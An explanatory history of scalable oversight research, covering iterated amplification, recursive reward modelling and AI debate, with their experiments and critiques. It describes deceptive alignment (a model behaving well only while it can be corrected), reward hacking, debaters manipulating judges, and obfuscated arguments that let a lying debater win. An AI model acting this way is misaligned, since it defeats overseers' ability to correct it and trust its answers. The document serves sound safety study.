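The person first splits the question into parts. For the transit system, they might ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. A copy of the model answers each part, and the person weighs the answers and gives an overall verdict. The model then trains to give that verdict without splitting the question. This makes the copies and the person's next verdicts slightly better, and the model trains on those verdicts in turn.

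Each part can be split in turn. The cost includes construction, maintenance and disruption to the neighbourhood, and one way to estimate construction is to look for comparable projects. But the person splits a question only once in each round. A copy that receives the question about cost answers it from what it has already learned, including from earlier rounds in which the person split similar questions.

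Christiano and his co-authors wanted the model to learn the person's values along with the skill. The person makes value judgements when combining the answers, such as how many minutes of saved travel time are worth a noisier street. The process uses no hand-written reward function or other external definition of a good answer.

AlphaGo Zero learned in a way similar to amplification. It used its network to search through possible moves, then trained the network to pick the moves that the search had found, which made the next search better. But every game of Go has a winner, which gave the training an external check that amplification lacks.

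### Sixty-four lockers

The method is easiest to follow on one of the paper's test tasks, which can be pictured as a puzzle about 64 lockers. Each locker contains a slip of paper with a locker number on it, and every number appears on exactly one slip. This kind of rearrangement is called a permutation, written *σ*. Someone starts at locker 5, goes to the locker named on its slip, reads the slip there, and so on. The task is to work out where they are after 64 steps.

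A person can answer this by asking two easier questions. They ask one copy of the model where 32 steps from locker 5 lead. If it says locker 17, they ask another copy where 32 steps from locker 17 lead. If that copy says locker 40, the answer to the original question is 40. The general rule for an even number of steps is:

*σ*<sup>2*k*</sup>(*x*) = *σ*<sup>*k*</sup>(*σ*<sup>*k*</sup>(*x*))

An odd number needs one extra step at the end. Halving takes 64 to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, which makes six levels. A single step needs no model, since the person can just open the locker. (The questions in the experiments apparently stopped at 63 steps, which takes five halvings.)

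Splitting every question all the way down wouldn't reduce the work, because it would end with 64 locker openings, as many as following the slips one by one. Training avoids this. The model starts by guessing at random, so at first only questions about 2 or 3 steps get correct answers, since they require only opening lockers. Once the model has learned those, its answers help with questions of 4 to 7 steps. After learning these, it can help with 8 to 15, then 16 to 31, then 32 to 63.

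Mistakes can build up in the same way, since an answer normally needs both halves to be right. If the model got 99% of the shortest questions right, and at each later level was as accurate as the answers it trained on, its accuracy would fall to 98%, 96%, 92% and finally about 85%. Christiano and colleagues observed a small loss from each level to the next. They partly guarded against errors by having the supervisor answer "?" whenever the copies' replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. They also began with 8 lockers and added more each time the model reached 85% accuracy.

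### Five tasks and their cost

To save the person's time, a second network learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. Training then runs four processes at once:

1. The person answers a question with the model's help, and the system records every sub-question, every reply and the final answer.
2. The second network trains on these records to predict what the person would ask and conclude.
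3. The second network takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the model's help.
4. The model trains to give those answers directly.

The experiments covered five tasks, all with simple rules for splitting a question:

| Task | Question | How to split it | Example splits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where do *k* steps from *x* lead? | Ask two questions about half as many steps | 7,000 |
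| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Ask for the values of the other two | 6,000 |
| Labelled groups | What label does the group containing *x* have? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from *x* to *y*? | Ask for the first stop, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Patterns with blanks | What do all the entries that fit the pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

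For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning, giving it the correct answers. The model trained by amplification learned the tasks without those answers, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question.

Supervised learning required tens of millions of correct answers, at least 400 times as many as the 6,000 to 24,000 example splits that amplification required. Christiano and his co-authors expected this advantage to carry over to realistic tasks, since splitting a question with help is easier than answering it alone. They also expected realistic tasks to need far more examples.

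No people took part in these experiments. A short hard-coded program split the questions and combined the answers, always using the correct rule. The authors wrote that the experiments therefore did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn the messy ways they might do it. They had also chosen the training questions so that every sub-question was reasonably common among them. In a real application, somebody would have to construct such a collection.

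The result therefore supports only part of the idea, namely that a model can learn steadily from answers that depend on its own earlier answers, with no outside check. That was worth finding out, because such a process could easily have failed to make progress.

### Why they expected it to scale

In the 2017 experiments, the supervisor stayed the same while the policy improved, so a good enough policy could eventually fool the supervisor. With amplification, the supervisor is a person working with the current model, so it improves whenever the model does. If several copies of the model working together always do better than one, the model always has something better to learn from. This is how the method was supposed to pass Christiano's test of scalability.

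The copies of the model do not need to work together efficiently. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, the model still has a better answer to learn from. They can also work one after another, which suits problems that a team would struggle to divide into parallel tasks. Each copy is trained only to answer the question it gets, so there are no competing interests to manage. Human organisations have all these difficulties, and many still achieve far more than one person could.

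The person does not need to see the whole problem either. They can keep splitting a question about a hundred-page design document until each part depends on only a few facts from the document.

Ideally, the trained model gives the answers that a huge hierarchy of people would give. If each person asked five sub-questions and the questions went ten levels deep, the bottom level alone would contain nearly ten million people. Christiano calls this imaginary hierarchy HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020) points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that a model would match HCH exactly only with infinite data, size and training time.

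This approach depends on two assumptions. The first is that people can split hard tasks into easier parts. Hubinger gives a possible counterexample, a task that needs a flash of insight that a hierarchy of people answering small questions might never have. The second is that training preserves good intentions. A well-meaning person working with well-meaning copies of the model has to form a well-meaning system, and the model trained on that system has to learn its intentions as well as its skill.

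### Ought's experiments with people

The research organisation Ought set out to test the first assumption using people in place of the model. It studied how much a group can achieve if each member sees only a small part of the problem, a subject it called factored cognition.

By July 2018 Ought (2018) had done only informal experiments, each with a single user, and was planning some with about five people. Someone who splits a question and then answers all the parts remembers the whole problem, which may make the task much easier. Ought wanted to know how much harder it would be for people who were isolated from each other. By the end of that year it had two web apps for such experiments. Mosaic imposed the question-and-answer structure of amplification, while Relay let people find their own ways of dividing the work.

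Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a change in its experiments that year. Participants had at first split up tasks, but now they split up the evaluation of an expert's work. By October more than 60 people were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments. The judges could read only 650 characters. The change brought Ought closer to DeepMind's proposal, which also had people judge results.

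The clearest result came from short, structured arguments that Ought wrote for true and false claims about film reviews. Ought (2020) found that people who evaluated a claim without its argument did no better than chance. When different people each checked a small part of the argument, their combined judgments did better, whether the argument had one level of supporting claims or two. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method brittle even for arguments this short.

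This is weak support for the assumption. Checking the parts helped, but evaluating two levels of claims about a film review is much simpler than designing a transit system. But small groups of people could not have tested the very large hierarchies that amplification is supposed to imitate, so the modest result is only weak evidence against the method.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Legg and four co-authors published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* in November 2018, extending the 2017 method of training an agent on human feedback. They proposed using the trained agent to help a person judge a second agent with a harder task, then using the second to help judge a third, and so on.

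They wanted a solution to meet three requirements:

- **Scalable:** it should still work for agents that are better than people at a wide range of tasks, since anything else would only be a stopgap.
- **Economical:** an aligned agent should cost no more and perform no worse than an unaligned one, so that nobody has a reason to build the unaligned one.
- **Pragmatic:** it should be good enough in practice, even if it does not solve every safety problem. Physicists have not unified gravity with the other forces, but they know enough to fly to the moon.

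The first two are close to Christiano's. The third helps explain why the DeepMind group preferred this work to foundational theory. They thought even complete formal solutions to MIRI's problems would leave a gap between the mathematics and the alignment of real agents, and for the time being they regarded the theory mainly as a source of intuitions. They called their programme "shovel-ready" because researchers could take an existing game, hide its score from the agent and start experimenting.

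The programme's premises are that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data and that, for many tasks, judging the outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing a whole novel for every training signal would take the user far too long. Assistants could summarise the plot and character development, check spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these tasks, though few could write a good novel. The user then judges the book from the assistants' reports. In another example, the agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and an assistant reviews it as a journal's referees would.

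Leike and his co-authors also appealed to the theory of computation. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Suppose someone wants a round trip that visits each of 20 towns once, using only certain roads. There are about 60 million billion possible routes, and every known method of finding one that works can take exponentially long in the worst case, but anyone can check a proposed route in 20 steps.

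With an assistant, the user can also judge some answers that they could not check alone. Write *φ*(*x*, *y*) for the user's approval of a proposal *x* after hearing the assistant's comment *y*. The best proposal is one that the user would approve whatever the assistant said:

∃*x* ∀*y* *φ*(*x*, *y*)

This means that some *x* exists for which *φ* holds for every *y*. Each further assistant adds another layer of this kind.

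The analogy is most convincing for things like routes, where everybody agrees on what counts as correct, and less convincing for novels, which have no agreed definition of good. The authors also admitted that the premise fails for yes-or-no questions, since recognising the right answer is then as hard as finding it. They thought asking for an explanation would restore the premise. But this works only if people notice when an explanation is wrong, and in 2017 a robot hand had fooled its judges by only appearing to grasp an object.

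The user's list of things to check also has to be complete. If no assistant checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, the agent may write any ending that raises its score on the other checks. The suggested remedy was to have one agent propose a list of checks and another look for omissions.

The authors left open whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to bigger mistakes in the next agent. If the mistakes stay small, each agent's alignment supports the case for the next agent's, as in a mathematical proof by induction. They thought that loopholes in the reward model might be the method's greatest weakness. In an Atari experiment they describe, a new agent was trained on a reward model that no longer received human feedback, and its predicted reward kept rising while its real score collapsed. They warned readers not to assume that simply carrying out the proposal would produce aligned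 agents.

### How the two methods differ

Leike and his co-authors compared their method with what they called imitating expert reasoning, which is close to what Christiano's team had tested. Their example was estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long shops and homes store them. If six million people each eat one a year and storage lasts two weeks, the answer is about 230,000. A model that imitates experts learns to ask these questions and combine the answers.

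With recursive reward modelling, the user only judges whether the result is good, and the agent can reach it by any method. The DeepMind group expected imitation of reasoning to produce systems that people could understand and trust more easily. But they thought it might not be competitive, because it depends on the quality of the expert's reasoning, just as the self-driving car that copies a driver is limited by the driver's slow reactions.

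Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are two versions of the same idea. Christiano used "iterated amplification" for any procedure that alternates between building a stronger supervisor out of the model and training the model on that supervisor's output, and Leike's recursive reward modelling fits that description. Christiano and his co-authors also expected that many real applications would use this supervisor to train a reward model. Both methods need someone to split a problem into parts, whether to answer it or to judge the result.

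### Yudkowsky's objections

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already criticised amplification in March 2018, in response to Christiano's earlier essays. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) includes Christiano's replies.

He argued that a system made of trustworthy parts is not necessarily trustworthy. In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. The answers may be excellent, but the person could not use the room to order the food they like. Similarly, thousands of decent people might each spend a day on a small piece of a problem that none of them understands. The system as a whole might understand the problem, but the people's decency would not influence what it did.

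As a test, Yudkowsky imagined agents who begin with arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, but no more. He asked how a large number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that requires calculus. He thought that if they managed it, they would in effect be running a program they did not understand and could not steer.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out a process that is not well-meaning, but said that misalignment comes from something in the system optimising for the wrong thing. His plan was to start with weak agents that did no such optimising, combine them in a way that made them more capable without introducing any, and repeat. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be split up, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where the two of them expected different results. The five tasks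 he published that autumn could not settle it, because steps such as halving a number are too simple to contain a hidden purpose.

Yudkowsky next objected that amplification had no independent way to check its results. AlphaGo's search works because the program can check whether it has won, but a network guided only by its own opinions, he argued, will not improve without limit by running for longer. Christiano accepted that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he thought that people with enough time would eventually reach good enough answers.

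Imitation was the part of the proposal that Yudkowsky liked. An exact copy of a person would have that person's properties and no others, whereas reinforcement learning can produce extra, unwanted behaviour that nobody thinks to check for. For example, it is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to make sure that it does not also use the computer's memory to send secret phone signals.

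But an inexact copy loses this protection, and he thought an exact one would require an AI so powerful that somebody would already need a way to align it. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He was relying on other research to let overseers see inside the model and to find the situations in which it would behave worst. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either was impossible.

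The last problem was the amount of computation required. Yudkowsky had heard of a version in which a million models would check each other's predictions. Christiano said he had offered this only as one possible approach and had since become pessimistic about it. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold one would almost certainly rule a method out.

In these replies, Christiano conceded that amplification needed at least two further solutions that nobody had. But he argued that MIRI's research faced most of the same difficulties, and that studying decision theory or logical uncertainty would not make them much easier. Such work looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He thought foundational theory would solve the problem mainly if people gave up large-scale machine learning altogether, which would be a serious handicap.

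Yudkowsky replied that he could not point to any MIRI paper that would align a powerful AI either. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, but maintained that the scheme did not work. His reply is perhaps the best argument in the exchange for choosing amplification over theory. Amplification was specific enough for an opponent to say which steps were missing, and some of those steps could be tested experimentally.

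### What a trained model pursues

Even if the person and the copies form a trustworthy system, the model that learns from them may not share their aims. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, described this problem for machine learning in general. Training selects a model for its behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose the city's engineers had recommended the best design in every training question about transit. One model might learn to compare the designs as the person would, while another might learn to agree with the engineers. The two models would give the same answers until the engineers recommended a design that wasn't the best.

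A worse possibility is a model with some unrelated aim that understands it is being trained. It might give good answers because bad ones would lead the developers to change it, and stop once they could no longer change it. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. A better supervisor provides better answers to learn from, but the danger remains because a deceptive model can learn to give those answers too.

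Hubinger's 2020 overview distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment is about whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective, and inner alignment is about whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. Amplification mainly addressed outer alignment, and Hubinger considered what would have to be added to address inner alignment.

In one version, the person and an earlier copy of the model regularly inspect the new model for signs of deception, using tools that show what happens inside it. Together they are at least as capable as anything the new model has learned to imitate. But the new model may become more capable than they are by finding a more efficient way to do the same work, and hiding deception may be easier than detecting it. They would therefore have to catch deception before the model began to hide it.

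Hubinger also suggested checking whether a model chooses each answer only by how close it is to what the hierarchy of people would say, which is a simpler property than honesty. Such a model has no reason to deceive anyone, while one that chooses answers for their later effects might. If inspectors could verify this property, they would not need to recognise every form of deception.

MIRI's comparison with evolution was meant to illustrate this problem. In a comment below Yudkowsky's post, someone, probably Christiano, replied that evolution did nothing to prevent people from acquiring other goals. Developers can train a model on cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour. They can also supervise it with a system that is nearly as capable, so the gap between the two need not be huge.

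By his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano was fairly optimistic about this kind of testing and about interpretability, while MIRI was pessimistic. He said he would learn a lot from seeing whether, despite modest efforts to prevent it, an AI ever behaved well just to win people's trust and betray them later. Anthropic's later results with a model that had learned to hack its rewards lend some support to his worry.

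The objection is serious, but it applies to nearly every method that trains a neural network, including learning from human comparisons. It is a reason to prefer foundational theory only if that theory helps people find out what goals a trained network has learned. Otherwise, it is mostly a reason to work more on interpretability and testing.

### How easy is judging?

Leike's premise that judging work is easier than doing it can now be tested more easily, because models produce research as well as answers. To help people supervise AI research, AI systems need to recognise good work.

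In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety experiments. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each proposal. They first worked alone, spending about six minutes on each, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

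Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% across all the revised scores. But among judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments with a gap of at least two points between the scores. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

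The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points, so the test is weak evidence of which model is better. It does show that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

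Fable 5 improved with more thinking, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. It did better on pairs written for different prompts, at 69%, and the authors expect that future models could close the gap. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

*TASTE* is an imperfect test of the premise. Leike and his co-authors had in mind a finished paper with its results, whereas judging a proposal requires guessing how the research will turn out. The answers *TASTE* treats as correct are also only other people's opinions. One reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough information to form a considered view. Models also did badly on a different test, *TastyBench*, in which they had to predict which papers would gain citations fastest, although its creators suspect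 that citations are a poor measure of quality.

AI systems do much better when researchers can measure the result. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI agents had found ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, in small models. In the deception test, the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents could try an idea, look at the score and try again, so nobody had to judge the idea beforehand.

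The premise therefore seems to hold when the outcome can be tested well, as with the round trip through 20 towns. It is much less certain for research proposals, where even experienced people disagree and models are not yet much help to them. This is a serious problem for recursive reward modelling, which was meant for tasks that people cannot easily judge. The assistants would have to judge the parts much more reliably than current models judge whole proposals.

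## Debate between AI systems (2018–2020)

In debate, two helpers work against each other, whereas in amplification and recursive reward modelling the helpers work with the person who has to judge. Two copies of a model argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides which copy won, and training makes each copy better at winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* while trying to understand amplification better. They hoped that telling the truth would be the way to win, even on questions far too hard for the judge.

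### The game and a question about holidays

Two copies of a model see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner based on an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. The copies usually give conflicting answers, but they may give the same one, and neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

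Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that the express passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further objection, she resigns and Bob wins.

A full comparison would also need to cover beaches, flights, jet lag, the weather in each month, every other destination and the objections to each of these points. With five possible replies at every turn, a six-turn debate could go 15,625 different ways. The judge sees only one of them, but can learn about the rest from it because each debater chooses the statement most likely to win. If Alice had known a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so the failure of her best objection is evidence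 that the others would fail too. Similarly, an amateur can watch a single game of Go between two professionals and learn something about which is stronger, without understanding the moves.

This works only under somewhat unnatural rules. A debater who changes position loses, so Alice cannot answer Bob by suggesting Hawaii, which would concede that Alaska was not the best choice. A debater needs only one successful attack on one of the opponent's points to win, however many other good points the opponent has made. And the judge must not stop the debate as soon as they feel sure, because they would have felt sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three.

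### What a quick judge can settle

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a fast program, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

If one model proposes an answer and the program checks it, together they can answer the questions in the class NP. These are questions whose correct answers have a proof that is quick to check, like the round trip through 20 towns. Irving and his co-authors compared this setup to the 2017 method of learning from human comparisons.

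When Alice has an opponent, her answer must hold up against every reply Bob could make. This adds a layer, as an assistant's comment does in recursive reward modelling, and each further turn adds another. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains all the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. One example is finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

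Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a dispute about a large calculation. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob accepts the first count, which is correct, and challenges the second. Alice then claims two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the count for 9 to 12. She claims that one of 9 and 10 is prime, and one of 11 and 12. Bob challenges the claim about 9 and 10, and Alice has to say which of them is prime. If she says 9, the judge notes that it is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

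The judge has only added a few small numbers and checked whether one number is prime. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but every split would still halve the range containing it. Narrowing 16 numbers down to one takes four splits, a million takes 20 and a billion takes 30. Alice's only safe strategy is to give the right total at the start.

The theorem assumes a judge who always applies the rules correctly and never gets the last small check wrong. It also assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, so Bob knows the true count in every half. Real people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and they may lose track of a long debate even if they could check each step. Many decisions also depend on weighing several kinds of evidence, whereas a debate follows one line of argument. One debater could summarise all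 the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. Irving and his co-authors thought this would work when the considerations simply add up, as primes do, but were unsure about other cases. They described the complexity results as "analogies only".

Even so, debate shows that the group did not object to mathematics itself. Unlike MIRI's theory, the group's theory described a game that developers could train a neural network to play, and anyone who doubted one of the theorem's assumptions could test that assumption.

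### Digits seen through six pixels

Language models could not debate in 2018, so the only experiment in the paper used images from MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke, and it was right 59.4% of the time. A second judge, which saw four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time.

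The debaters saw the whole picture. The honest one named the correct digit, the liar named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel of the stroke to the judge. With six pixels, each debater revealed three. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. The debaters were not trained. Instead, a search program with full access to the judge chose each move by trying out 10,000 ways the game could continue. The liar got nine games per picture, one for each wrong digit, and needed to win only one.

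The researchers also tried a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

| | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, with random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Honest debater wins, liar names no digit | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Honest debater wins, liar names a digit first | 88.9% | 85.2% |

Having the lying debater name its digit first makes a large difference, because the honest debater can then choose pixels that rule out one lie instead of nine. Most of the successful lies passed off a digit as an 8 or a 9, for example a 5 as an 8, probably because of the rules. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by pointing to a gap in the stroke, but the rules allowed only pixels inside the stroke.

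The experiment shows that a judge can learn more from a contest between an honest player and a liar than from random evidence, but it is not evidence about human judges. The judge was a network without a person's reluctance to give up beliefs, and the liar could only choose which real pixels to show. The researchers also assigned the roles of honest player and liar, so the experiment did not test whether a model would learn to be honest. They did make honesty the better strategy in this game, and training would have to discover that strategy.

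### Why they expected it to scale

The argument for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The judge in the 2017 method did not improve along with the policy, whereas the critic in debate is a copy of the same model and improves at the same rate. If Christiano's party planner proposes a hall with no heating, its opponent should be capable enough to point this out, and the judge then only has to check whether the hall has heating.

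Debate also had a good chance of meeting the requirement that safe systems be able to compete. It doesn't restrict the design of the network. Training two copies of a model against each other gives each an opponent of the right strength, a method that had already worked very well for Go and chess. A reward model can judge most of the debates to save human time.

Irving and colleagues saw one advantage of debate over amplification. In amplification, a person has to think of the right sub-questions, while in debate the models look for the points that matter. For example, finding the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs takes a tree of questions about ten levels deep. A debate takes two statements, because one model names a destination and the other can name a better one if it exists.

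"AI safety via debate" (2018) describes several ways the method could fail. Two copies of a model that have both become honest might forget how to spot lies, and lying could then win debates again for a while. A very capable model might manipulate the judge, although short statements would make this harder and its opponent could win by exposing the attempt. The paper also acknowledges that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous, but it finds no less adversarial version that is safer. If both copies were rewarded for appearing honest, for example, they could agree on a consistent set of lies.

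An equally strong critic does not help if the judge prefers the lie. If the planner's client does not believe that halls can be cold in May, Bob may do better by agreeing with the client, and both copies will learn to do so in training. The central claim is therefore about people at least as much as about AI, and in 2018 nobody had properly tested it on people.

### People in place of the models

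In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that researchers could test debate without waiting for better language models, by having people play both debaters and the judge. This would be "a pure social science experiment", which most safety researchers had not been trained to run. Irving and Askell also announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists for this work.

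Irving and Askell expected debate to magnify a judge's good and bad tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to drop a bias once somebody points it out might reach conclusions beyond their unaided ability, while one who enjoys hearing their prejudices confirmed would train the debaters to confirm them. This suggests a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm, though Irving and Askell called the idea only an intuition. They did not know which side of the threshold people were on. If most people were below it, researchers might still find or train "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals.

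A good debate experiment has to show that the *winning* strategy is honest. It isn't enough that honest debaters usually win, since most people have little practice at defending a falsehood. The experimenters must know the right answer, but the judge must find the wrong one plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge and have too little room to write out a complete proof. The judge also needs some facts to check, which rules out questions like the result of a coin toss that the judge will never see.

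Informal trials with human debaters showed how easily a debate experiment can mislead. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and described it to a judge, and each could show the judge a single pixel. The honest debater usually won. But the judge could also identify the honest debater by giving each one 15 seconds to list as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details quickly, while an AI might not. In another trial, experts debated a question about theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected the mistake.

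*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the more systematic debates that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The researchers settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need little mathematics but confuse most people. One puzzle is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

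Free-form debate did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on it. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking new ones. The debaters often just repeated their most persuasive points. This contradicted the theory, in which the honest debater can always force the dishonest one to defend the one false claim.

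Barnes and colleagues therefore split the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters made a short argument and listed objections to the other's. The next round addressed only one of those objections, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This made evasion harder but exposed a new problem with ambiguous terms. In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The ice alone does displace more water afterwards, but the tub would overflow only if the whole object displaced more. The liar used whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and explaining the trick took more than the 250 characters available.

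The remedy was cross-examination, which lets Bob question a copy of Alice from the moment she made the claim, before she knew which step he would attack. Bob attacks the overflow if the copy says she meant the ice alone, and the increase if it says she meant the ice and the air. If copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, this takes debate beyond PSPACE to the larger complexity class NEXP. Human debaters can't be copied, so the participants approximated the method, for instance by going back and replaying the debate from the point where an answer came as a surprise.

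The team had given up statistical comparisons so that it could change the rules quickly, and it reported problems and remedies rather than success rates. The evidence is therefore informal, but it was enough to show that honesty has no automatic advantage in an ordinary argument. At the start of 2020, it was still unclear whether better rules could give honesty an advantage.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

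In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the improved rules did not solve a problem they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know is wrong, but neither can find the mistake.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose Alice falsely claims that it is prime and picks some number *X* in the range where the factors might be. She argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which without locating the factors. If he guesses a range, Alice splits it in two and repeats the argument. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 ranges, nearly all of which contain no factors, so Alice's claim about whichever range the judge finally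 inspects will almost certainly be true.

Bob can explain why the quick test is reliable. But Alice can object to his proof just as he objects to her argument, by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere but she can't tell where. The judge sees two long arguments that both pass every check anyone makes, because every step in Bob's is right and almost every step in Alice's is too.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would succeed, since Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. But the same method works for any false claim *F*. Alice picks a statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true and asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". The first assertion is wrong if *A* is false, and the second is wrong if *A* is true. She then defends each assertion in the same way, and however often she repeats this, only one of the final claims is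 false. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. These looked much like honest arguments, which were also long and could also fail because of a single wrong step. To favour the honest side, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim, which is probably unrealistic.

This problem did not arise in the theory because its debaters had unlimited computing power, so Bob always knew where the mistake was. Nobody had expected that of real models, but the hope was that they would have compact ways of understanding a problem and could use these to find the weak point in an argument too long for anyone to read. Barnes and Christiano now thought this "overly optimistic". An expert may be right because of long experience, which does not help to locate an error in an argument built from quite different steps. If the debaters' computing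 power is limited, debate settles only the questions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also toss coins. The 2018 analogy had placed training without an opponent in a similar class.

They thought amplification had the same weakness, because someone can split a question into parts that the model cannot answer. However, their evidence had a gap. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, someone, probably Barnes, replied that nobody had tested this systematically.

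Leike thought people had drawn too strong a conclusion. While leading OpenAI's alignment team, he wrote that there had never been good reason to believe that debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling would scale indefinitely. He did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a serious obstacle for some time on the tasks he cared about most, such as alignment research. He suspected that interest had instead faded because few people wanted to run more toy experiments or more debates between humans, and because language models were not yet good enough for much beyond writing critiques.

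Leike required less of these methods than Christiano had. Obfuscated arguments are a good reason to think debate in its 2020 form was not scalable in Christiano's sense. A method that works only for somewhat superhuman systems could still be very useful if those systems help find the next method. But alignment research is an odd task to treat as an easy case, since experienced researchers often disagree about which safety proposals are good.

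### Rules that make hidden flaws unprofitable

Later theoretical work covered debaters with realistic limits on computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debate rules under which an honest debater always succeeds with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. The rules also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, a problem the 2018 paper left open.

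These rules require the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible in practice, because a model's own calculation can be short while the version that people could follow is far too long to produce. The rules therefore give up the main attraction of debate, which was that nobody had to go through the whole argument.

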